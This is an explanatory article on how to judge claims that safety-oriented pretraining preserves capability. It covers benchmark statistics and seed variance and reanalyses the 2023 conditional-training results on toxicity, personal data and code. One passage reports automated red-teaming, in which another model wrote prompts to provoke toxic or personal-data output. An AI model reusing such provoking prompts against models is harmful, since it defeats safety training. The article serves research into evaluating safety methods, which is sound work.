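# Claims of unchanged capability in conditional and safety-oriented pretraining

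## What a claim of unchanged capability has to show

Safety-oriented pretraining aims to make a language model safer by changing the text it first learns from. Most safety training happens later, when a developer teaches a model already trained on a large part of the web to refuse dangerous requests. Since 2023, several research groups have moved part of this work into pretraining by labelling harmful text, rewriting it, or adding new text about well-behaved AI systems. They usually reported that the model became safer and that its scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

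The statement about test scores is a claim of capability parity, meaning that the changed model is as capable as an unchanged one within a stated margin. Such claims matter because developers under commercial pressure have a reason to skip a method that carries a safety tax (capability lost, or extra resources spent, for a safety measure). Researchers use much the same words for three different findings. Some looked for a difference and did not detect one, some showed that any difference must be small, and others measured a loss and judged it minor. To tell these findings apart, a reader needs the model size, the training budget, the choice of tests, the comparison model and the number of runs.

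### Training stages and changes to the data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Midtraining then continues the same kind of training on a smaller, selected mix of data. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using supervised examples, preference data or reinforcement learning.

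Control tokens are special tokens that developers add to training text to mark a property such as "good", "bad" or "potentially unsafe". In conditional training, developers assign each segment a token based on a scorer's ratings, so that they can later prompt the model for highly rated text. A safety-annotated corpus is pretraining text that developers have scored for harm and then tagged, rewritten or annotated with comments according to the score. Synthetic alignment documents are model-written articles, stories or papers in which AI systems behave as their developers intend.

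The experiments range from a 124-million-parameter model in 2023, through the 1.7 billion parameters of SafeLM in 2025, to 6.9 billion in early 2026 and production-scale models after that. A standard estimate puts them on one scale:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token to make the model's prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 23 billion tokens, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations per run. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, or 8.8 × 10²¹ operations, about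 fifty times as many.

The estimate is rough. Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not separate the compute used by attention, which grows with the square of the text length, from the compute used by the other layers. It also leaves out the compute used to score or rewrite the corpus with another model, and two runs with equal C can differ greatly in data quality.

### The benchmarks and how researchers score them

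The same few tests appear in nearly every study. The question counts below for MMLU, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, GSM8K and TriviaQA are the ones Madaan and colleagues used; other evaluation set-ups differ by a few questions.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, four options | 14,042 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder questions from school science exams, usually four options | 1,165 | 25% |
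| ARC-Easy | Easier questions from the same exams | 2,376 | 25% |
| PIQA | The more workable of two ways to reach an everyday physical goal | 1,838 | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, five options | 1,221 | 20% |
| Winogrande | Which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | 1,267 | 50% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems with a number as the answer | 1,319 | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia with a short free answer | 11,313 | 0% |

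Researchers usually score base models on multiple-choice tests by answer probabilities. They compute how probable each option is as a continuation of the question, and count the question as correct if the right option is the most probable. The option can be a letter or the full text of the answer, and this choice can change the score considerably. The 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.9% on MMLU with letters, which is about chance, and 37.5% with the same weights and full answer texts, a format known as cloze. A 13-billion-parameter model from the same group stayed near chance on letters until about 800 billion tokens of training, when its letter score rose sharply and passed its cloze score.

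GSM8K and TriviaQA require generated answers. A program extracts the answer from the model's text and compares it with the key, so the score depends partly on the extraction program. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction rule for one fixed model, and its GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. Sampling also adds noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Reading the answer probabilities directly removes that noise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds in an idealised case where question difficulty is spread evenly.

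Probability scoring is therefore more precise, but it detects fewer kinds of problems. A control token that leaks into the output, or a habit of refusing or moralising, could spoil a written solution without changing how the model ranks four short answer options. A study of safety-oriented pretraining that reports only probability-scored tests therefore gives rather little evidence of how the model performs when people use it.

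### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose two models each answer about 75% of PIQA's 1,838 questions correctly. If we follow Miller and treat the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, each score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,838), or 1.01 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.43 points, and the 95% interval is about ±2.8 points (1.96 standard errors on each side).

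If the unchanged model scores 75.5% and the changed one 74.0%, the difference is not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.3, so the data are compatible with a four-point loss as well as with no loss. If a benchmark is small enough, it will show no significant difference between any two models.

A parity claim reverses the usual burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The researcher then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, usually with two one-sided tests, one against a loss of that size and one against a gain. If each test uses the 5% level, this is equivalent to requiring that the whole 90% confidence interval lie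 inside the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the somewhat stricter 95% interval, and a margin justified by something like a known noise level rather than a round number.

Researchers who care only about lost capability can test for non-inferiority, which requires only that the lower end of the interval stay above the negative margin. This test often suits a safety method, but an unexpected gain also deserves attention because it may mean that the two models differ in something besides the intervention.

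The table shows how invented results would read with a margin of two points.

| Difference from baseline | 95% interval | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.3 to +2.3 | No difference detected; a loss of three points remains possible |
| −0.5 | −1.3 to +0.3 | Parity within two points |
| −1.5 | −1.9 to −1.1 | A real loss, and parity within two points |
| −3.0 | −3.8 to −2.2 | A real loss beyond the margin, whatever adjective goes with it |

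As in the third row, a loss can be real and still lie within the margin, so whether it is statistically significant and whether it is large enough to matter have to be assessed separately.

Papers rarely declare a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model equals its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. When a paper states no margin, a reader can still calculate the tightest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does with its own results. If two models have equal PIQA scores and their answers are independent, that margin is about 2.4 points, so the result could support a claim of parity within three points but not within two.

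A paired comparison gives a narrower interval because both models answer the same questions and get the same result on most of the easy and very hard ones. When the two scores are nearly equal, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and n is the number of questions. If two models each scored 75% and their results were independent, d would be 37.5% and the interval would be ±2.8 points, the same as before. In the public evaluation records that Singh collected, the median d between compressed models and their originals was 12%, which would narrow the PIQA interval to ±1.6 points.

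Separately trained models resemble each other less than a model resembles its compressed copy. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller members of Pythia, an open family of research models, ten times at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size agreed only moderately in their answers, with a Cohen's kappa near 0.5 (1 is full agreement, 0 is agreement by chance). On a two-option test where models pick both options equally often, they would therefore disagree on a quarter of the questions. With d = 25%, the PIQA interval is ±2.3 points. Larger models probably agree more often, so a realistic figure for them lies between this one and the one for a compressed copy.

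The same quantity fixes how many questions a parity test needs. Singh gives the requirement as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

for margin m, an 80% chance of success and a true difference of zero. If d is 25%, a margin of two points takes about 3,860 questions, more than twice what PIQA has, while a margin of three points takes about 1,720. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Few of the tests in common use are large enough, taken singly, to certify parity within one point, and any real difference between the models pushes the requirement up further.

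Researchers can run the paired calculation only if they keep both models' answers to every question. Readers who have just the two published percentages can calculate only the wider interval, which treats the two scores as independent.

### Opposite movements and floor effects

Studies often sum up capability as an average over several tests. Here is an invented case.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Changed model | Difference |
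|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 75.0% | 77.0% | +2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.0% | 42.0% | +2.0 |
| Winogrande | 60.0% | 61.0% | +1.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.0% | 7.0% | −5.0 |
| Average | 46.75% | 46.75% | 0.0 |

The average is unchanged, but the changed model solves over 40% fewer GSM8K arithmetic problems than the baseline. With 1,319 questions, the interval on that difference is about ±2.2 points, so the loss is much larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The gains on the other three tests are within their own intervals.

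Gains and losses also cancel out within a single test. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and found an average gap of 0.58 points, although 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. If the questions that went from right to wrong shared a topic, such as chemistry in a model trained on data with hazardous passages removed, the total score would not show it.

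A claim of unchanged capability needs test scores, because models with similar training loss (the error in next-token prediction) can still score differently on tests. Zhao and colleagues tested two changes to the attention mechanism that left the loss within 2.4% and 3.0% of the baseline's but lowered the average score on twelve tests by 16 and 6 points, respectively. They found this mismatch mainly in changes to attention, so it may be smaller when only the data change.

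A different problem, called a floor effect, arises when scores are so close to chance that a real loss of ability could barely lower them. Suppose that an intervention destroys a third of a model's knowledge of MMLU's subjects, and that the model guesses evenly among the four options whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer.

| Invented model | Known before | Known after | Score before | Score after | Drop |
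|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% | 2% | 27.25% | 26.5% | 0.75 points |
| Large | 60% | 40% | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

The proportional damage is the same in both models. Anyone would notice it in the large model, but in the small one it falls inside an interval of about ±1.0 point, even with MMLU's 14,042 questions, so the researchers would report no significant change.

The correction for guessing makes this visible. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate c, its score is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

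corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, a PIQA score of 75% becomes 50%, and a fall from 75% to 72% becomes a fall from 50% to 44%, about an eighth of the measured ability. The correction adds no precision, because the error bars double too, from ±2.8 points to ±5.6. It also assumes that models guess evenly, when they actually rule out some options and lean towards others. The corrected scale is still better for judging whether a drop is minor, and it quickly shows when the original score was barely above chance.

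Such floors are common at the model sizes in question. All the Pythia models of van der Wal and colleagues, up to 410 million parameters and 300 billion tokens, performed at chance on ARC-Challenge and Winogrande. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and gave them the birth years of three people, followed by statements that three others were born in the same years. The models could only guess when asked for the birth years of the second group. A comparison at that scale cannot show whether an intervention harms multi-step reasoning, because neither model can do it.

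A finer measure than accuracy helps in part. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer text instead of by whether they answered correctly. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores across models with how much one model's score varies late in training, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. But in the runs of Madaan and colleagues, a similar measure for GSM8K improved less steadily over training than accuracy did.

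### Variation between training runs

The intervals above reflect only how much the scores of these two particular models would vary with different questions. A claim about a training method must also account for seed variance, the spread in scores between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

Madaan and colleagues measured the variation between runs by training a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the initial weights. The last column below is their standard deviation multiplied by 2.77 (1.96 times √2). Two single runs of the same recipe would differ by no more than this amount 95% of the time.

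| Benchmark | Mean score | Corrected for guessing | Standard deviation across runs | Range for two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 76.9% | 53.9% | 0.39 | ±1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 19.6% | 0.87 | ±2.4 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0.52 | ±1.4 |
| MMLU, letters | 25.9% | 1.1% | 0.49 | ±1.4 |
| MMLU, cloze | 37.5% | 16.6% | 0.12 | ±0.3 |

Two runs of one recipe can therefore differ on GSM8K by a third of the score. All ten runs also used the same data order, so the table leaves out variation from that source. This variation is unlikely to be small, since *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, in 300-million-parameter models, changing the data order alone produced nearly the same spread in final loss as changing the initial weights alone.

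Averages over many tests vary less between runs. Three baseline runs by Zhao and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on a twelve-test average, and three runs at 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.56 points for models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu reports larger variation, with accuracy swings of 2 to 4% between seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, but these are differences between runs rather than standard deviations, and the two accounts roughly agree on a test like ARC-Challenge.

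Three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.21 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.11 to 1.3. Small samples also miss the occasional bad run. Most of van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs behaved alike, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with clearly worse scores. If one of those two had been the only baseline in a safety experiment, almost any intervention would have appeared harmless.

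The obvious reason so few studies repeat their pretraining is the compute it takes. The ten runs behind the table took 8.8 × 10²² operations by the 6ND estimate. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls replication with independent seeds uncommon in pretraining comparisons at this scale, and cites two recent comparisons, covering 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method only once.

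Comparing scores from the last checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run can tell a researcher which benchmarks to distrust, and it takes less compute than training a second model. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between separate runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. On ARC-Challenge, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run covered a range of 1.7 points. This check does not replace a second run, because variation within one run can't show whether the whole run was unlucky.

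Many papers print error bars that readers can easily mistake for variance across pretraining seeds. Error bars over questions, prompts or sampled answers describe one fixed set of weights, and error bars over finetuning restarts describe one pretrained model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much variation these can miss. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the seed, and finetuned each on a new task. Pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. They then finetuned seven of the models fourteen times each. Restarts from the same model gave similar results except in borderline cases, and the pretraining seed accounted for most of the spread. The task was artificial and chosen to be hard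 to generalise, so ordinary benchmarks should not be expected to show a sevenfold range. The problem still applies to them, because an experiment that changes pretraining but repeats only the finetuning has just one pretraining run for each condition.

### What the baseline has to match

The baseline is the model without the intervention, and comparing the two models isolates the intervention's effect only if they are otherwise alike. Zhao and colleagues came close to this because they changed the architecture. Every 1.2-billion-parameter run used the same corpus, shuffle and training recipe, and the compute per step stayed within 0.13%. Researchers who change the data cannot keep the corpus identical, so they have to decide what to hold constant instead.

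- Total tokens. Added documents either lengthen the training or displace ordinary text. In both cases the baseline should train on the same total, with ordinary text in the place of the additions. Control tokens and inserted comments use up part of the budget too.
- Data quality. Rewriting a harmful page may also tidy it, and a filter may remove junk along with danger. Gains from cleaner text can then offset a loss from the intervention, and the sum looks like parity. Such gains are easily large enough: *ReScraper* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models with five seeds on each of two differently processed web corpora, and the worst run on one corpus beat the best run on the other.
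- Amount of synthetic text. Model-written text can shift scores for reasons unrelated to its message. At 3 billion parameters, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a preliminary phase of training on artificial bracket sequences raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three seeds. The fair comparison for synthetic alignment documents is an equal volume of text from the same generator on neutral subjects.
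- Data order. Text near the end of training can influence a model differently from text near the start, so the additions and their substitutes in the baseline should occupy the same positions. Matching the order removes a systematic difference. It does not remove seed variance, because very small disturbances early in training are enough to send two runs apart.
- Post-training. Both models should go through the same post-training, with the same examples, and researchers should test them before and after it. The results of Yang and Park give a reason for the second test: models that look alike at the end of pretraining can respond quite differently to the training that follows.

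## 2023: Control tokens in a 124-million-parameter model

The simplest way to keep a model from learning toxic language is to delete toxic text before training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for an alternative because, they wrote, filtering out all undesirable content "severely handicaps the capabilities" of language models. They cited a 2021 DeepMind experiment, although the DeepMind researchers had called the effect "moderate".

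### What filtering cost in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reported that experiment in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned web corpus of about 365 million documents. They scored each document with Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and trained each filtered model only on documents below a chosen score.

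The capability test in the table is LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. The last column gives the share of non-toxic prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Training text | Documents kept | LAMBADA accuracy | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 50.1% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 48.5% | 28% |
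| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 43.9% | 20% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 34.9% | 17% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | 41.9% | – |

The model trained on the most heavily filtered data did worse on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, although it trained for as many steps as the other 1.4-billion-parameter models. But only 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so nearly all of the 78% that the filter discarded was probably harmless.

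The lightest filter lowered the LAMBADA score by 1.6 points. LAMBADA has 5,153 test passages, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points if the two models' answers are independent, so the scores alone do not establish a loss. The same filter cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by more than a third.

Part of the measured drop in performance also follows directly from the filter's purpose. Under the heaviest filter, the error in next-token prediction rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes a related problem with benchmarks. Even when the filter kept 96.3% of the corpus, the model did worse than an unfiltered one on LAMBADA and on lm1b, a test of next-word prediction. The researchers then found hate speech in the lm1b test text, so a model could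 score lower on lm1b just because it was worse at predicting hate speech.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxified models became worse at understanding and continuing African American English, because the toxicity data used to detoxify them wrongly linked the dialect with offence. Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with their filters. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but also weakened models' generalisation and their ability to recognise toxic text.

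These results show that the more ordinary text a toxicity filter removes, the more it handicaps the model, but not that every such filter does so severely.

### Tagging instead of deleting

In their version of conditional training, Korbak and colleagues kept the undesirable text and labelled it. A model can learn vocabulary and facts from an offensive sentence, and the label lets it also learn that it should not produce sentences of that kind.

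1. A program splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. A scorer rates each segment.
3. The program puts a "good" token before a segment whose rating reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before any other segment.
4. It leaves a random 1% of segments without a token.
5. The model trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
6. To generate text, the user starts the model with the "good" token and blocks it from producing the "bad" one.

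Leaving 1% of the text untagged slightly improved one capability measure and had a negligible effect on safety. The researchers suspect that untagged text falls outside the training distribution of a model trained only on tagged text.

Standard pretraining maximises the log-probability that the model assigns to a document:

L(x) = log π(x¹, x², …, xⁿ)

Here π is the model's probability and xⁱ is the i-th segment. Conditional training maximises the same quantity with the tokens included:

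L_cond(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where cⁱ is "good" if the rating R(xⁱ) is at least the threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. The training algorithm stays the same and only the data change. Because the tokens are part of the sequence, the model also learns to predict them, which amounts to learning to imitate the scorer.

The researchers compared this with four other ways of using the same ratings:

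- Filtering drops every document whose average rating is below a threshold and repeats the remaining documents until they fill the token budget.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of well-rated segments as usual, but lowers the probability of each token in a badly rated one.
- Reward-weighted regression keeps every segment and multiplies its contribution by exp(R/β), so that better-rated segments count for more. The constant β sets how much more.
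- Advantage-weighted regression does this token by token, and uses the difference between the segment's rating and the rating that the model had predicted at that point.

The researchers call the whole family of methods "pretraining with human feedback", but no person rated the training text. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments that people had labelled. They detected personal data, such as names, addresses and card numbers, with Scrubadub, which combines pattern matching with a model that recognises names. They used an automatic checker to test Python code against PEP8, the language's official style guide.

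The thresholds for the "good" token were strict. For personal data and Python style, a sentence or line qualified only if the detector found no problems. For toxicity, the cut-off was a probability of about 0.0006. In comments on a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers explained that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the "good" token. Most "bad" sentences were therefore harmless, and a model prompted with the "good" token imitates a narrow and unusually mild part of the web. They added that they had not systematically compared the model's capabilities under the two tokens.

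### Training set-up and safety results

Every model had 124 million parameters and used the architecture of GPT-2-small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the 6ND estimate. The toxicity and personal-data experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public corpus, and those on code used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

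Scoring the corpus takes additional compute. Detoxify is about as large as the models, so by the same estimate, scoring the text once took about a third as much compute as one training run. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add less than 1%. A developer can also reuse the scores in later runs.

To measure safety, the researchers generated 4,096 short samples without a prompt and scored them with the same classifier that had tagged the training text. Mean toxicity fell from 0.0141 for the standard model to 0.0011 for the conditional one, a factor of about 13. Because the researchers used the same classifier for training and testing, it is unclear how much of the drop human readers would notice. Welbl and colleagues had found that human raters judged detoxified models less toxic, but that after strong detoxification, most samples with high automatic toxicity scores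 were false alarms.

The researchers then had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts to provoke bad output, over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal data, conditional training kept the average score up to ten times lower than standard training did. The most effective toxicity prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one. But in the other two experiments, the most effective prompt drew worse output from the conditional model, with 0.058 detections of personal data per character against the standard model's 0.036, and 0.71 style violations per character against 0.41.

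Tagging throughout pretraining also worked better than adding tags later. The personal-data score ended at 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for only the second half of the tokens, and 0.0023 with tags for only the last tenth. Adding two new tokens to a partly trained model caused a notable drop in capability over the next 100 million tokens.

### Similarity to GPT-3 and LAMBADA

The main capability measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from GPT-3, at that time a far more capable model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers drew N = 4,096 samples from GPT-3 and calculated

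D ≈ (1/N) Σ log [p(xₖ) / π(xₖ)]

where p(xₖ) is the probability that GPT-3 gives to its own sample xₖ and π(xₖ) is the probability that the small model gives to it. A lower value means that the small model finds GPT-3's text less surprising.

This measures how closely a model resembles GPT-3, which only partly overlaps with its ability. Korbak and colleagues point out that the measure favours models trained by standard pretraining, because GPT-3 was trained that way. If GPT-3 produces an offensive sample and the small model has learned perfectly never to write such text, π(xₖ) is zero and the divergence is infinite. A successful safety method therefore has to score worse than the baseline on such samples.

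Conditional training increased the divergence, but the researchers describe it as the best trade-off among the five methods. On each of the three tasks it was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method did better on both safety and divergence. A model trained with a method on that frontier can still be much less capable than one trained the standard way, so this finding compares the safety methods with each other and is little evidence that conditional training matches standard training. The researchers had also used the divergence, together with the safety score, to choose each method's threshold and other settings, so it is a less independent check than the tests they ran afterwards.

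LAMBADA provides better evidence. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard training in both text experiments. Most of the other methods lost accuracy, especially in the toxicity experiment, and Welbl and colleagues had already found that heavy filtering caused large losses on the same test. Since LAMBADA can detect this kind of damage, the lack of a drop under conditional training is informative.

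The researchers pretrained one model for each method and published these scores only as bars in a chart. With 5,153 passages, the 95% confidence interval on a difference between two independent models is at most ±1.9 points, whatever their accuracy, and variation between pretraining runs adds further uncertainty. The LAMBADA scores therefore suggest that a large loss in predicting prose is unlikely, but a loss of one or two points is possible.

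### GLUE after finetuning

The researchers used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, they added a small classifier on top of the pretrained model and trained the whole network on that task's examples. This measures what the model has learned about language without having it write any text.

They repeated the finetuning three times for every model and task. They also finetuned a GPT-2 network with random weights, which shows how well a model can score without pretraining. The table gives the mean scores.

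| Task | Question for the model | No pretraining | Toxicity: standard | Toxicity: conditional | Personal data: standard | Personal data: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 11.3 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.0 | 34.9 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 79.9 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 88.9 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
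| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 28.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| QQP | Are two questions equivalent? | 68.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 57.8 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 58.1 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 51.8 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 58.5 |
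| Average | | 53.4 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 72.5 |

Korbak and colleagues conclude that conditional training matches standard training most closely, which looks reasonable from the averages in both experiments. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, but the usable range is much narrower. A network without pretraining averages 53.4, and OpenAI's own GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on much more text, reaches 76.0. Standard pretraining on the toxicity data raised the average by 18.7 points over no pretraining, and the conditional model's gain was 0.7 points smaller, or about 4%.

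The average also combines tasks whose scores changed differently. On MNLI, the conditional toxicity model scored 1.7 points lower, a loss of about 8% of the gain from pretraining. Finetuning noise can't explain the gap, because the standard deviations across the three finetuning runs were 0.28 and 0.17. The choice of questions can't explain it either, because MNLI has about 19,600 test items, which gives an interval of about ±0.8 points.

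Variation between pretraining runs could still explain the result. The error bars come from three restarts of finetuning on one pretrained model, so they don't measure that variation, a problem Yang and Park's experiments illustrate. The project's code page, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), lists one pretrained model for each method and task, which suggests that no condition had a second pretraining run.

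The standard models for toxicity and for personal data are close to a repeated baseline, since both trained on 1.95 million Pile documents with the same learning rate and batch size. Their scores differ by 0.5 points on MNLI and 1.5 on MRPC. The 2.1-point drop on MRPC is therefore not much larger than the gap between two models with no safety intervention, and MRPC's test set is small, with 1,725 sentence pairs. The MNLI drop is over three times the gap between the standard models, and the conditional model scored below both. Two runs are very few, but the most natural reading is that there was a small real loss on MNLI.

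If the finetuning noise is independent between tasks, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly −1.3 to 0.0 points for the difference in average score between the conditional and the standard toxicity model. This interval does not account for variation from the pretraining seed. A standard deviation of 0.3 points between pretraining runs could put two runs of the same recipe 0.8 points apart.

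The researchers chose the finetuning settings for each task by testing the standard toxicity model, then used them for all the other models, which put conditional training at a disadvantage. Settings chosen separately for the conditional model might have recovered some of the loss.

There is no sign of a capability loss in the personal-data experiment. The conditional model averaged 0.4 points more than the standard one, but nearly all of this difference comes from CoLA, and the two models are level on the other seven tasks. Personal data may be easier to tag without side effects, since a sentence containing a phone number differs little from one without. The results do not show whether this or chance explains the difference from the toxicity experiment.

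The GLUE results also give little support to the belief that filtering greatly reduces capability. The filtered toxicity model averaged 71.0, only 0.4 points below the conditional one, and scored higher than it on five of the eight tasks, even though the filter was severe. The researchers said in forum replies that they kept the best 25% of documents and trained on them four times over, though the code page labels the filtered models "median", which would suggest that half remained. Either heavy filtering did little harm at this size, or GLUE after finetuning is not sensitive enough to detect it. The drop in LAMBADA accuracy for the filtered toxicity model points to the second explanation, which also weakens GLUE as evidence of parity for conditional training.

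The larger losses of the two regression methods should also be read with caution, because part of their apparent loss on toxicity was probably due to batch size. In that experiment, the advantage-weighted model averaged 66.0 and the reward-weighted model 58.2. Both trained in batches of 1,024 sequences, while the standard and conditional models used batches of 64, so the regression models received one sixteenth as many weight updates from the same number of tokens. In the personal-data experiment, where every method used batches of 64, the advantage-weighted model averaged 72.7 and the reward-weighted model 70.1.

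### HumanEval

For the Python models, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. They reported pass@10 and pass@100, the chances that at least one of 10 or 100 generated programs passes a problem's tests. HumanEval is the only benchmark of those used that requires longer written output.

Here every method fell further behind standard training than on the text benchmarks, except that filtering matched standard training on pass@100. Filtering and both regression methods matched or outperformed conditional training. Korbak and colleagues state this in their results but give the scores only in a chart.

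The size of the loss is hard to judge because scores at this scale are so low. The documentation of *CodeParrot*, a code model with 110 million parameters, gives a pass@10 of 6.57% and a pass@100 of 12.78%, or about 11 and 21 of the 164 problems. At such scores, the interval for a difference in pass@100 can be as wide as ±7 points, so a difference of one solved problem means very little. The HumanEval results neither prove a substantial loss nor support parity.

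A mismatch between the training and HumanEval formats may explain some of the gap. During training, nearly every line of code followed a "good" or "bad" token. When the researchers scored samples for style, they let the model write "good" before each new line and removed the tokens afterwards. On HumanEval, they supplied one "good" token at the start and blocked both tokens from then on. The model had to write whole functions without further tokens, although only about 1% of lines in training had lacked one. The researchers did not test this explanation, but their reason for leaving some segments untagged suggests that the format matters.

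The divergence results fit the same account. The researchers measured how closely the Python models resembled Codex, a larger code model that replaced GPT-3 in this experiment. They inserted a "good" token between all the lines for this measurement, and conditional training did well. Korbak (2024) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that filtering did worst of any method on this measure for code. Yet filtering was the only method to match standard training on HumanEval's pass@100. So, at least for code, resemblance to a stronger model was a poor predictor of whether programs worked.

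If the tagging format caused the HumanEval gap, tagging whole files or leaving more lines untagged would probably reduce it. Tagging whole files might weaken the safety effect, since the researchers found that tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging documents. Until someone tests these alternatives, the gap should be treated as a drawback of the method as the researchers used it.

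### The published claim and the size of the experiment

In their abstract, Korbak and colleagues write that conditional training "maintains the downstream task performance of standard LM pretraining", both before and after finetuning. This is fairly accurate for the LAMBADA and GLUE averages if "maintains" means that no large difference appeared. It is not accurate for HumanEval, where they report a wider gap in their results section. They acknowledge in the conclusion that filtering did better on that test, but the abstract mentions no exception.

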